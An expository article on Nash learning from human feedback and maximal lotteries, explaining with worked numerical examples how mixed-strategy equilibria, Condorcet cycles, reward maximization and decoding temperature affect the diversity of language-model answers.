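# Mixed-Strategy Equilibria and Output Diversity in Language Models

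## What it means for a language model to play a mixed strategy

In game theory, a mixed strategy chooses among several actions at random, with fixed probabilities, while a pure strategy always chooses the same action. Both ideas apply to language models, because a model defines a probability for every possible answer to a question, and the software that runs it draws one answer according to those probabilities. Some recent training methods treat two models that answer the same prompt as players in a game, with human preference as the payoff. They train a model towards the game's equilibrium, a strategy that no rival can beat on average. When the equilibrium is mixed, as it sometimes is, proponents say it keeps the model's answers varied, so that some of them suit people with minority tastes.

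### Scoring answers

A model's *policy* is its probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces an initial policy, which developers then adjust using human judgments. Most often, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats these choices as samples from a *preference function*, written P(y ≻ y'), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y'. If 60 people in 100 prefer y, then P(y ≻ y') = 0.6 and P(y' ≻ y) = 0.4. For an answer compared with itself, P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

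The standard method, reward maximization, compresses all of these comparisons into one score per answer. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which links scores to choices like this:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

Here r(y) is the score, or reward, of answer y. Only the gap between two scores matters. With no gap, people split evenly. With a gap of 0.2, 55 percent prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, 88 percent do. Developers fit the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula. They then train the policy to raise its average reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

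Halpern and colleagues give an exact solution to this training problem. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β·r(y)), where β is large when the penalty is weak. For example, two answers might start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.2, meaning that 55 people in 100 prefer the first. The trained policy then gives the first answer 88 percent of the time at β = 10 and more than 99.99 percent of the time at β = 50.

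### Playing for preference

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the score and worked with the preference function directly. They extended it from answers to policies: P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from policy π to an answer drawn from policy π'. Their method, Nash learning, looks for the policy

π\* = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ]

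This objective selects the policy whose worst result against any rival is highest. It defines a two-player game in which the first player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the second picks π' and receives P(π' ≻ π). The game is constant-sum because a person choosing between two answers always picks one winner, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and would swap payoffs if they swapped policies.

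Those two properties determine the value of the game. When a policy plays against a copy of itself, the two receive equal payoffs that add up to 1, so each receives 1/2. No policy can therefore guarantee itself more than 1/2, since the rival can always copy it. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold it, and by symmetry this common value is 1/2. So an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

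A policy's *support* is the set of answers to which it gives positive probability. Every answer in the support of the equilibrium π\* scores exactly 1/2 against π\*, the same as π\* itself, so none is better than the others against that opponent. No answer can score more than 1/2 against π\*, or a rival who always gave that answer would beat it. The scores of the answers in the support, weighted by their probabilities, must also average 1/2, because that average is the score of π\* against itself. If any of these answers scored less than 1/2, the average would fall below 1/2.

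The guarantee is an average over people and draws, so it does not ensure anything for a particular person. A policy can satisfy it even if, on every prompt, it pleases the same 55 percent of the population and disappoints the other 45 percent.

### Majority winners and cycles

Whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed depends on which responses majorities prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a model must name a color for five people. From best to worst, two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is a *Condorcet winning response*, one that a majority prefers to each alternative in a head-to-head comparison.

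When such an answer exists, the equilibrium is pure, because any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to a rival that always gives the winning one. In the color example, the equilibrium policy is to answer blue every time, including to the two people who rank blue last.

Reward maximization can pick a different answer. If the scores can take any value and the data cover all pairs of answers, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, the term in voting theory for an answer's average share of wins against the alternatives. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons (five people each compare it with two alternatives), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward, and a policy optimized strongly enough for this reward answers red, though most people prefer blue. The two methods pick different answers here, but both end with a single answer.

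So neither method rules out *mode collapse*, the loss of variety in a model's outputs after training. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) argue that when a majority prefers one response, Nash learning tends to make the model give that response almost deterministically.

The equilibrium requires mixing only if there is no majority winner. (If two leading answers tie exactly, mixing is allowed, but any split between them is equally good.) Condorcet found in his *Essai* of 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle. *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"* (Monjardet, 2005), a history of French work on voting, gives the simplest case, with three voters and three options. One voter ranks them x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and the last ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so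 the group's preferences are inconsistent even though each voter's are consistent. A set of answers like this is called a *Condorcet cycle*. A single score per answer cannot represent it, because x would have to score above y, y above z, and z above x.

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. A player who always throws rock loses to anyone who throws paper, and always throwing paper or scissors has the same weakness. A player who throws each with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. Randomizing helps only because it leaves opponents no predictable choice to exploit.

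The analogy fits a language model more loosely than the mathematics suggests. A rock-paper-scissors player randomizes because an opponent might learn the pattern, but a deployed chatbot has no such opponent. The "rival" in Nash learning is any other policy the developer could have trained instead, and the argument for mixing is that no such policy would win a majority of comparisons against the mixture. This is a way to justify a choice to a population, and someone who does not care about pairwise majorities has no reason to accept it.

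In a mixed equilibrium, every answer in the support must tie with the mixture, and this requirement determines the probabilities. Suppose 65 percent of people prefer a to b, 75 percent prefer b to c, and 60 percent prefer c to a. Relative to an even split, a gains 15 points against b and loses 10 against c, so it ties overall only if b and c occur in the ratio 2 to 3. Answer b loses 15 points against a and gains 25 against c, so a and c must occur in the ratio 5 to 3. The equilibrium is therefore 50 percent a, 20 percent b and 30 percent c. An answer's share of the mixture is a poor guide to how many people want it. Answer b has the largest winning margin but the smallest share, because in a three-answer cycle each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the contest between a and c is the closest.

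With more answers, the equilibrium gives positive probability only to answers in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every answer outside the group by majority.

### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists studied this equilibrium decades before large language models existed. Germain Kreweras considered it in 1965, and Fishburn (1984) proposed it independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. Fishburn's procedure collects votes on every pair of alternatives, uses them to construct a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", and draws the winner from that lottery. It always selects a majority winner when there is one, and it never selects an alternative if everyone prefers some other one. Such a lottery is now usually called a *maximal lottery*. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social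 Choice* that economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists each rediscovered it or a variant of it between 1992 and 2010.

Among the early versions, Kreweras's counts only which side won each pairwise vote, others use the margin of victory, and Fishburn's definition allows both. In the cycle above, counting only winners turns the game into rock-paper-scissors and gives each answer a probability of 1/3, while counting margins gives 50, 20 and 30 percent. Nash learning uses the margins. Its payoff P(y ≻ y') is half the margin plus 1/2, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. On this basis, Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery. In their account, a language model is already a voting rule with a random outcome, because training turns people's recorded preferences into a distribution over answers.

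Brandl and colleagues also gave the strongest formal argument for maximal lotteries over other lottery rules. They proved that, among rules that return lotteries and meet conditions such as being continuous and rarely returning more than one lottery, only maximal lotteries have two properties. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the merged group chooses it too. The second is that adding variants of one alternative leaves the other alternatives' probabilities unchanged, and the variants split that alternative's probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. The original proof described an electorate by the fraction of voters with each set of preferences. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters.

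According to the same 2015 work, the lottery randomizes only when majorities are cyclical or tied. Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most real political elections have a majority winner, so the lottery would often just pick that candidate. But a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, far more than the handful of candidates in an election.

### One draw per user

Suppose a model has learned to give answers a, b and c with probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 percent, and a million people send it the same prompt. About 300,000 of them receive answer c. The company that runs the model can see these shares in its logs, but each user normally sees a single answer and cannot tell from it that others were possible. A user who would prefer c has a 30 percent chance of getting it.

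A user who asks the same question in five fresh conversations has an 83 percent chance of seeing c at least once. That figure doesn't apply to asking for "another answer" in the same conversation, because the earlier exchange becomes part of the prompt, and the policy for the new prompt may be quite different from the old one. Cai and Zheng also point out that additional samples are redundant when the policy is nearly deterministic.

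Brandl and colleagues discuss the same distinction for voting. People who dislike risk may reject a lottery for a one-off decision but accept it for a recurring one, such as where a group of coworkers goes for lunch, because the luck evens out over time. The choice of a chatbot's answer recurs constantly for the company but happens only once for a person who asks one question about a medical decision.

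The shares also depend on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Models produce text in small units called tokens, and most systems let the operator set a *temperature* T. The software raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches 0, always picks it.

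For one-token answers, a temperature of 0.5 turns the 50/20/30 mixture into roughly 66/11/24, and greedy decoding makes the model always answer a. Both lose the equilibrium's guarantee. Because 60 percent of people prefer c to a, the greedy version wins only 40 percent of comparisons against a rival who always answers c, and the version at 0.5 wins 46 percent. A temperature of 2 flattens the mixture to about 42/26/32, which loses narrowly to a rival who always answers a.

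Sampling can reproduce a mixture only if the model's own probabilities already contain it, and temperature is a crude tool for correcting them. It never changes their order, and one setting cannot correct several of them at once. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt states the probabilities and the model has to choose accordingly. Raising the temperature made the immediate answers of Qwen3.8, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), less extreme. But at every temperature, each of the open-weight models tested missed at least five of the nine target probabilities by a statistically significant amount. Gemma 4, another of these models, chose the more likely action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers where the stated probabilities were unequal.

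When answers are longer than one token, greedy decoding may not produce the model's most likely recommendation, because it picks the most likely token at each step. For example, a model might recommend the train 60 percent of the time, using three different opening words 20 percent of the time each, and the bus 40 percent of the time, always using a fourth. Greedy decoding would choose the fourth word and recommend the bus.

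### Where the randomness comes from

A model that gives different answers to the same prompt is not necessarily playing a mixed equilibrium. Part of the variation may come from the sampling temperature, which the operator can change without retraining the model. A high temperature makes almost any policy look diverse, while greedy decoding makes even a mixed one look pure.

A trained model can also keep randomness from its starting model. In the exact solution for reward maximization with a KL penalty, every answer that had some probability at the start keeps some at the end. If the starting model favored one of two answers 80 to 20 and people like them equally, the trained model still favors it 80 to 20. That split comes from the pretraining text, not from anyone's preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore object to using the penalty, or stopping training early, as a remedy for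 collapse, because both keep the model near a starting point that nobody chose for its fairness. The same objection applies to Nash learning, since Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty, with weight τ, to their game.

The randomness that the equilibrium itself requires remains when the penalty shrinks to zero, does not depend on the starting model, and disappears once one answer beats every other by majority. As a rough check, suppose 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers. The equilibrium without a penalty is then pure, so if a Nash-trained model splits 70 to 30 between them, the split comes from its penalty, its decoding or incomplete training. Munos and colleagues claim that the equilibrium can be "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than the reward optimum. That claim is about the randomness that preferences require, so diverse outputs are weak evidence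 for it until someone has ruled out the other sources.

A training algorithm treats two paraphrases of one recommendation as different answers. Halpern and colleagues note that the same substantive answer commonly appears in many forms, through paraphrase, reordering or a change in length. This kind of variety does little for a person who wanted a different recommendation.

Suppose several paraphrases of an answer do equally well against every answer with different content. By the second property that Brandl and colleagues proved, adding these paraphrases doesn't change the probabilities of the other answers, so the total probability of the paraphrased content stays the same as if it had one wording. How the paraphrases divide that probability depends on people's preferences between them. If people are exactly indifferent, any division is an equilibrium. If 55 percent prefer one wording to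 each of the others, that wording takes the whole share and the rest get zero probability. Real paraphrases only approximate this condition, but the tendency to settle on one wording matters for measuring diversity. By a count of distinct strings, a model that makes a single recommendation in ten wordings looks more diverse than a model that makes three different recommendations, each in one fixed wording.

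## Three groups with circular preferences

The first support for the claim that Nash learning suits people with diverse preferences was a worked example by Munos and colleagues. They described a population whose majority preferences are circular, solved for the equilibrium, and compared it with the answer that reward maximization would choose. The example has only three possible answers, so a reader can solve it by hand and see how the equilibrium mixture relates to the population.

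### The population

The answers are y1, y2 and y3. Each of three groups has a preference within only one pair of answers and splits evenly on the other two pairs. The group sizes depend on ε (epsilon), which measures how far the population is from an even three-way split.

| Group | Preference | Share of the population | Share at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y2 over y1 | 1/3 − ε | 23.3% |
| 2 | y1 over y3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% |
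| 3 | y3 over y2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% |

Munos and colleagues give formulas in ε. The figures for ε = 0.1, in this table and below, are calculations from those formulas, not results from the paper.

Giving each answer a single score cannot describe the preferences of any one of these groups. Group 1, for example, splits evenly between y3 and y1, and between y3 and y2, so the Bradley-Terry model would have to give all three answers the same score. Equal scores would imply an even split between y1 and y2, but group 1 always prefers y2 to y1.

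The share of people who prefer y2 to y1 is all of group 1 plus half of everyone else, or (1/3 − ε) + 1/2 · (2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2. The other two comparisons work the same way.

| Majority preference | Share who hold it | At ε = 0.1 | Margin at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 over y1 | 2/3 − ε/2 | 61.7% | 23.3 points |
| y1 over y3 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 69.2% | 38.3 points |
| y3 over y2 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 69.2% | 38.3 points |

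Each margin equals the size of the one group that has a view on that pair, because the people without a view cancel out. The three majorities form a Condorcet cycle.

### The margin rule

Each of these answers loses to another, so a policy that always gives the same one can be beaten. A mixture of only two can also be beaten, because one of the two beats the other and so wins more than half the time against the mixture. The equilibrium therefore has to use all three. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states this result for any three-answer cycle, whatever the sizes of the majorities.

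Now let a be the margin of y2 over y1, b the margin of y3 over y2, and c the margin of y1 over y3. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities of the three answers in the mixture. Every answer in the support has to break even against the mixture, which gives one equation per answer:

- for y1: c·p3 − a·p2 = 0
- for y2: a·p1 − b·p3 = 0
- for y3: b·p2 − c·p1 = 0

The first equation gives p2/p3 = c/a and the second gives p1/p3 = b/a. The third adds nothing new. So

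p1 : p2 : p3 = b : c : a

and each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The rule covers every three-answer cycle, including the 50/20/30 mixture in the earlier example. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study the same payoff table as a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors. They prove that larger versions, in which each option loses to the next one around a ring and ties with the rest, also have an equilibrium that uses every option.

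In the three-group population, a, b and c are the shares of groups 1, 3 and 2, respectively. The equilibrium is therefore y1 and y2 with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 with probability 1/3 − ε, as Munos and colleagues report. At ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 38.3, 38.3 and 23.3 percent. As a check, y1 loses by 23.3 points to y2, which appears 38.3 percent of the time, and wins by 38.3 points against y3, which appears 23.3 percent of the time, so its expected margin is zero.

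This example proves that a mixed strategy can be the best policy under the Nash objective. At ε = 0.1, a policy that always gives y1 loses to some rival by 61.7 to 38.3 percent, and a policy that always gives y2, or always gives y3, loses by 69.2 to 30.8. The mixture wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival.

### What reward maximization chooses

Reward maximization selects y1 for this population when ε is positive. If ε = 0.1 and the training data compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates that determine the Bradley-Terry ranking are 53.8 percent for y1, 50 percent for y3 and 46.3 percent for y2. The fitted scores are about 0.1 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.1 for y2. The 0.2 gap between y1 and y2 implies that 55 percent of people prefer y1 to y2, but only 38.3 percent do. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, training on these scores makes the model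 answer y1 every time.

Choosing y1 is partly defensible, because every answer in a cycle loses to another and, at ε = 0.1, y1 has the smallest worst loss of the three. The equilibrium mixture only ties with a model that always answers y1, with each winning exactly 50 percent of the vote. Group 1 prefers the mixture in 69.2 percent of its comparisons, group 2 leans towards y1, and group 3 has no preference. The only argument for the mixture is that no rival beats it, whereas a model that always answers y2 beats one that always answers y1.

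The scores also depend on which answers the raters compared. Munos and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, weighted by how often those answers appear. Different data therefore produce different scores if the model cannot represent the true preferences exactly. If raters in the three-group population compared answers drawn from the equilibrium mixture, each answer would have a win rate of 50 percent, so all three would get equal scores.

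The dependence on data matters most when a developer trains in rounds. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely and the developer trains with β = 10. After the first round, the model gives y1 about 67 percent of the time, y3 24 percent and y2 9 percent. If the developer then collects new comparisons between this model's answers, y1 wins about 54 percent of its comparisons, y2 53 percent and y3 39 percent, so y1 keeps a narrow lead.

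With a weaker penalty, β = 20, the model gives y1 about 87 percent of the time after the first round, and the order of the win rates changes. Against this model's answers, y2 wins 58 percent of comparisons, y1 wins 52 percent and y3 wins 34 percent. The second round would then score y2 highest and start to train the model away from y1.

Chasing the cycle in this way can still be useful. Lazarsfeld and colleagues analyze fictitious play, in which each player always gives the best single answer to the other's past choices. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, when both players start from the same point, they keep moving around the cycle. No individual policy along the way is the equilibrium mixture, but the average of their choices over time converges to it.

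### Small changes in the population

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than reward maximization to who is in the population. In a population of 3,000 people, with 994 in group 1 and 1,003 in each of the other groups, ε = 0.002 and a policy that maximizes reward without a penalty always answers y1. If six people from each of the other groups move into group 1, ε becomes −0.002 and that policy always answers y2. In the equilibrium, the probability of y1 and y2 falls only from 33.4 to 33.2 percent each, and that of y3 rises only from 33.1 to 33.5 percent.

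A penalty removes the jump. With β = 20 and equally likely starting answers, the reward-trained model gives y1 about 34.7 percent of the time before the 12 people move and 32.0 percent after. But the split is nearly even because the starting model's was, not because of the population.

The equilibrium lottery can also jump when the weights of the user groups shift slightly. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* with an example in which English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users compare three AI models. In both groups, 80 percent prefer model 1 to model 2 and 80 percent prefer model 2 to model 3. But 80 percent of the English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while 80 percent of the Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1.

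Applying the margin rule to the paper's numbers shows that a small change in the population can greatly change the equilibrium. When English speakers make up 49 percent of users, the preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and model 2 about 1 percent. At 51 percent, a majority prefers model 1 to each of the others, so model 1 gets all the probability. Reward maximization chooses model 1 in both cases, so it is the stable method here.

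The reward optimum changes abruptly only when the two highest scores are equal, and the equilibrium changes abruptly only where there is more than one equilibrium, as when English and Spanish speakers are equally numerous. Brandl and colleagues show that populations with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare. Munos and colleagues placed their population at ε = 0, where all three reward scores tie and the equilibrium is unique. Their comparison is correct at that point, but it doesn't establish that the equilibrium is more stable in general.

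### Whom the mixture serves

Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium better aligned with human diversity because it gives nearly equal probability to three answers, "one being preferred by each category of humans". When the groups are equal in size, each group's preferred answer gets a probability equal to the group's share. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities no longer match the shares. The following table is calculated from their formula, not taken from the paper.

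| Group | Share of the population | Probability of its preferred answer | Probability of the answer it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 38.3% (y2) | 38.3% (y1) |
| 2 | 38.3% | 38.3% (y1) | 23.3% (y3) |
| 3 | 38.3% | 23.3% (y3) | 38.3% (y2) |

The smallest group's favorite answer appears 38.3 percent of the time, while the favorite of the much larger group 3 appears 23.3 percent of the time. Groups 2 and 3 are the same size, but group 2 sees its preferred answer more often than the one it rejects, while group 3 sees the one it rejects more often.

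This follows from the margin rule, under which the probability of y3 equals the margin between y1 and y2. That margin equals the size of group 1, the only group with no view on y3. The same holds for the other two answers, so in this population each answer's probability is the share of people with no view on it.

An answer can become less likely when more people want it. Suppose the three groups start out equal and group 3, which wants y3, grows to half of the population, leaving a quarter in each of the others. The probability of y3 falls from 33.3 to 25 percent, and the probability of y1 rises to 50 percent. Because y3 now beats y2 by a larger margin, the mixture needs more of y1, which beats y3, to stop a rival from winning with y3.

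A mixture that matched the groups' shares would not be an equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, y1 and y3 would each have a probability of 38.3 percent and y2 23.3 percent, and a rival who always answered y1 would beat the mixture by 54.6 to 45.4 percent. Khalaf and colleagues propose another alternative, the robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate in whichever group does worst. In the three-group population, it gives each answer a probability of 1/3 for every value of ε, so the probabilities don't depend on group sizes.

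No method that uses only the pairwise percentages could reliably match the population's shares, because different populations can produce the same percentages. For example, the percentages at ε = 0.1 could also come from a population in which 38.3 percent rank the answers y1, y3, y2, 30.8 percent rank them y2, y1, y3, and 30.8 percent rank them y3, y2, y1. In this population, y2 and y3 are equally popular as first choices, but the equilibrium is the same as before and gives y2 38.3 percent and y3 23.3 percent.

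### Adding and removing answers

The mixture also depends on the cycle being at the top of the ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example with four answers in which some form a cycle but the equilibrium is pure and always gives the fourth. Similarly, if a majority of the three-group population preferred a fourth answer to each of y1, y2 and y3, the model would give only that answer and none of the three groups' favorites.

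The example therefore doesn't show how often real preferences are circular, which depends on the number of answers and raters. Khalaf and colleagues computed the maximal lottery over whole AI models from votes on LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two models, and it put all of its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But votes pooled over many prompts tell us little about preferences among the possible answers to one prompt.

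Removing an answer can matter just as much. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) proves that maximal lotteries are not "regular", meaning that adding an option can raise the probability of an existing one. In its example, two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the losing option has probability 0. Adding a third option that completes a cycle raises the loser's probability to 1/3. In the three-group population at ε = 0.1, y1 has a probability of 38.3 percent only because y3 is available. Without y3, the equilibrium would be to always answer y2, and the 38.3 percent of people who prefer y1 to y2 would never see y1.

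## A 51 to 49 split between two answers

Two answers cannot form a cycle, so one of them has a majority unless people divide exactly evenly. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer answer A and 49 percent prefer answer B. If a policy gives A with probability q and a rival gives A with probability q', the policy's win rate is

1/2 + 0.01 · (q − q')

The factor 0.01 is how far A's support is above one half. Because it is positive, raising q always helps, whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium is to answer A every time. If 99 percent of people preferred A, the factor would be 0.49 and the equilibrium would be the same. The equilibrium depends only on whether A's support is above or below one half.

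The size of the majority affects only how much a policy loses by mixing. If 51 percent of people prefer A, a policy that splits its answers 51 to 49 loses to a rival that always gives A by 50.49 to 49.51. The equilibrium policy avoids that half-point loss by always giving A, so the 49 percent who prefer B never get it.

A policy trained by reward maximization also answers A every time. With only two answers, scores can match the population's preferences exactly (a gap of 0.04 in A's favor gives the 51 to 49 split), so Nash learning has no advantage here. Both results assume no KL penalty.

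An all-or-nothing rule is also sensitive to noise in the data. About one in four samples of 1,000 comparisons from this population would have a majority for B, and a model trained on such a sample without a penalty would always answer B.

### Several answers from one model

A model could serve both groups by offering several answers and letting each person choose. Cai and Zheng study a setting where a model draws k answers to a prompt, the user picks the best, and the model wins if the user prefers that pick to a rival model's single answer. They look for policies whose guaranteed win rate approaches 100 percent as k grows, a property they call universal alignment.

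Their Proposition 4 proves that the Nash learning policy can lack this property. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, they construct a population in which k draws from the equilibrium policy can't guarantee a win rate above 1/2 + ε, however large k is. There are two answers, A and B, and a share 1/2 + ε of the population prefers A. Setting ε = 0.01 gives the 51 to 49 population. The equilibrium policy always answers A, so 100 draws produce 100 copies of A, and a rival who answers B still wins 49 percent of users.

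Voting theorists had already studied a similar problem, choosing a committee. In *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call a committee stable if no group of voters would all prefer another committee whose size is proportional to the group's. They extend this definition to lotteries over committees and prove that a stable lottery always exists, including when voters judge a committee by their favorite member.

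Cai and Zheng adapted this line of work to show that some distribution over sets of k answers beats any single answer at least k/(k+1) of the time. But it is hard to train a model to produce such a distribution. With 1,000 possible answers and k = 3, the distribution might have to cover a billion ordered combinations, and developers build training software for models that give one answer at a time. Finding the distribution also takes a game between a player that gives k answers and a player that gives one, so self-play training would need two models.

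### A game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng's main result is that an ordinary model, which gives one answer at a time, can reach the same guarantee if it learns from a different game. In this game, each of k + 1 players chooses a policy and draws one answer from it, and the player whose answer a user likes best wins. With k = 1, this is the two-player game of Nash learning.

The proof is short:

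1. The game is symmetric, and a standard theorem ensures that it has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, π\*.
2. When all k + 1 answers come from π\*, no player has an advantage, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k+1).
3. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching. So any other policy, playing against k draws from π\*, also wins with probability at most 1/(k+1).
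4. The k draws win the remaining comparisons, which make up at least k/(k+1) of the total.

The argument extends the one for two players, in which a policy scores 1/2 against its own copy. The guaranteed win rate is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and 9/10 for nine. Each k has its own game and equilibrium policy, so a developer has to decide before training how many answers users will see. The latest version of the paper proves that if a policy trained for k draws is used with only j, it still wins at least j/(k+1) of the time.

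No method can guarantee a win rate above k/(k+1) for every population. Cai and Zheng prove this with a population that has no preferences among k + 1 possible answers. Its members choose at random among the answers they see, so a model that shows k answers against a rival's one wins exactly k/(k+1) of the time, whichever answers it shows. They also prove a bound for users who rank all m possible answers, with every ranking equally common. Some answer appears among the model's k draws with probability at most k/m, and a rival who gives that answer limits the model's win rate to k/(k+1) · (1 + 1/m). For two draws and 100 possible answers, the limit is 67.3 percent.

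The first of these bounds also shows that a high win rate doesn't necessarily mean users got something they wanted. Even if users don't care which answer they get, nine answers beat one 90 percent of the time because the model has nine of the ten entries. The theorem only limits how often users prefer a rival's single answer to all k of the model's answers, although Cai and Zheng's summary for the ICML 2026 conference describes the approach as getting closer and closer to satisfying almost everyone.

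The guarantee also shrinks when the rival can offer several answers. The latest version of the paper proves that the best possible guarantee is k/(k+j) against a rival that draws j answers independently from one policy. If both sides offer the same number of answers, the guarantee is 1/2, as in Nash learning.

### Two draws for the 51 to 49 population

Cai and Zheng don't work out the result of their game for a population split 51 to 49, so the hand calculation in this section, for k = 2, isn't from their paper. It assumes that preferences are strong, so people pick their favorite answer whenever they see it, and that identical answers share a win, so a person who sees two copies of A picks each with probability 1/2.

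Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let q be the probability with which each of the three players gives A. A player who gives A can win over two groups:

- People who prefer A pick this player with probability 1 if neither rival gave A, 1/2 if one did and 1/3 if both did. On average, that is 1 − q + q²/3.
- People who prefer B pick this player only if both rivals also gave A, and then with probability 1/3. On average, that is q²/3.

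Weighting the two groups by their sizes, the player's total probability of winning is p(1 − q) + q²/3. In a symmetric equilibrium, each of the three players wins 1/3 of the time, and if the equilibrium uses both answers, giving A must do exactly that well:

p(1 − q) + q²/3 = 1/3

This simplifies to 3p(1 − q) = (1 − q)(1 + q), so

q = 3p − 1

The formula applies when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. At p = 0.51, the policy gives A 53 percent of the time and B 47 percent, and two draws from it win at least 2/3 of comparisons against any single answer. The Nash learning policy always gives A, so two draws from it guarantee a win rate of only 51 percent.

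A minority of less than one third still gets nothing. Suppose both rivals give A. A player who also gives A wins 1/3 of the time, and a player who gives B wins over everyone who prefers B. Giving B is better only if more than a third of people prefer it. For general k, the minority must exceed 1/(k+1) of the population. The equilibrium condition for larger k is

p = q(1 − q^k) / (1 − q^(k+1) − (1 − q)^(k+1))

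The following table solves this equation for several populations. Each entry is the probability of A in a single draw.

| Share who prefer A | k = 1 (Nash learning) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 53% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 67.8% | 60.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 87.9% | 70.7% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.4% |

As k grows, the mixture approaches the population's shares, which some other methods target directly. At small k, the equilibrium still heavily favors the majority. When 70 percent of people prefer A, the policy for two draws always gives A, so the 30 percent who prefer B never see it. That policy meets Cai and Zheng's optimal guarantee of 2/3, but against a rival who also answers A, it reaches 2/3 only because it supplies two of the three copies.

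When each user in the 51 to 49 population sees two draws from the mixture, those who prefer A see it at least once 78 percent of the time, and those who prefer B see it 72 percent of the time. Overall, 75 percent of users see their preferred answer, compared with 51 percent if the model always answers A. With a single draw from the same mixture, the figure is 50.06 percent, slightly worse than always answering A. So the gain comes from letting users choose, and it disappears if the company shows each user only one answer.

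Showing only one answer lowers the win rate only slightly, though. If identical answers split the win, a single draw from the 53/47 mixture wins at least 49.5 percent of comparisons against any single answer. For any population split between two answers, the policy designed for two draws wins at least 47.9 percent of comparisons when it draws only one, well above the 1/3 that the theorem guarantees.

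Two independent draws from the 53/47 mixture are identical half of the time, which wastes one of the user's two choices. A model that always showed one A and one B would let everyone see their favorite, and it would win at least 74.5 percent of comparisons against a single answer. Two independent draws would win only 41.7 percent of comparisons against this pair. The bound of 2/3 is optimal across all populations, but a coordinated pair can do better when there are only two possible answers.

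### When the two answers are identical

These results depend on how wins are counted when the model and its rival give the same answer. Munos and colleagues give each side half a win, as does the formula at the start of this section. For users who rank the answers, Cai and Zheng give the model a full win if the rival's answer is identical to the model's best answer, because the user has no reason to switch. This rule appears in the first version of their paper, from January 2026, and the latest version keeps it in its main definitions.

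Under the full-win rule, the two-player game has a mixed equilibrium at 51 to 49 even though A has a majority. A policy that always answers A wins 100 percent against a rival who gives A but only 51 percent against a rival who gives B. If it gives A with probability q, its win rates against those two rivals are 0.49 + 0.51q and 1 − 0.49q. Both equal 75.01 percent at q = 0.51. So the best policy gives A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent, matching the population.

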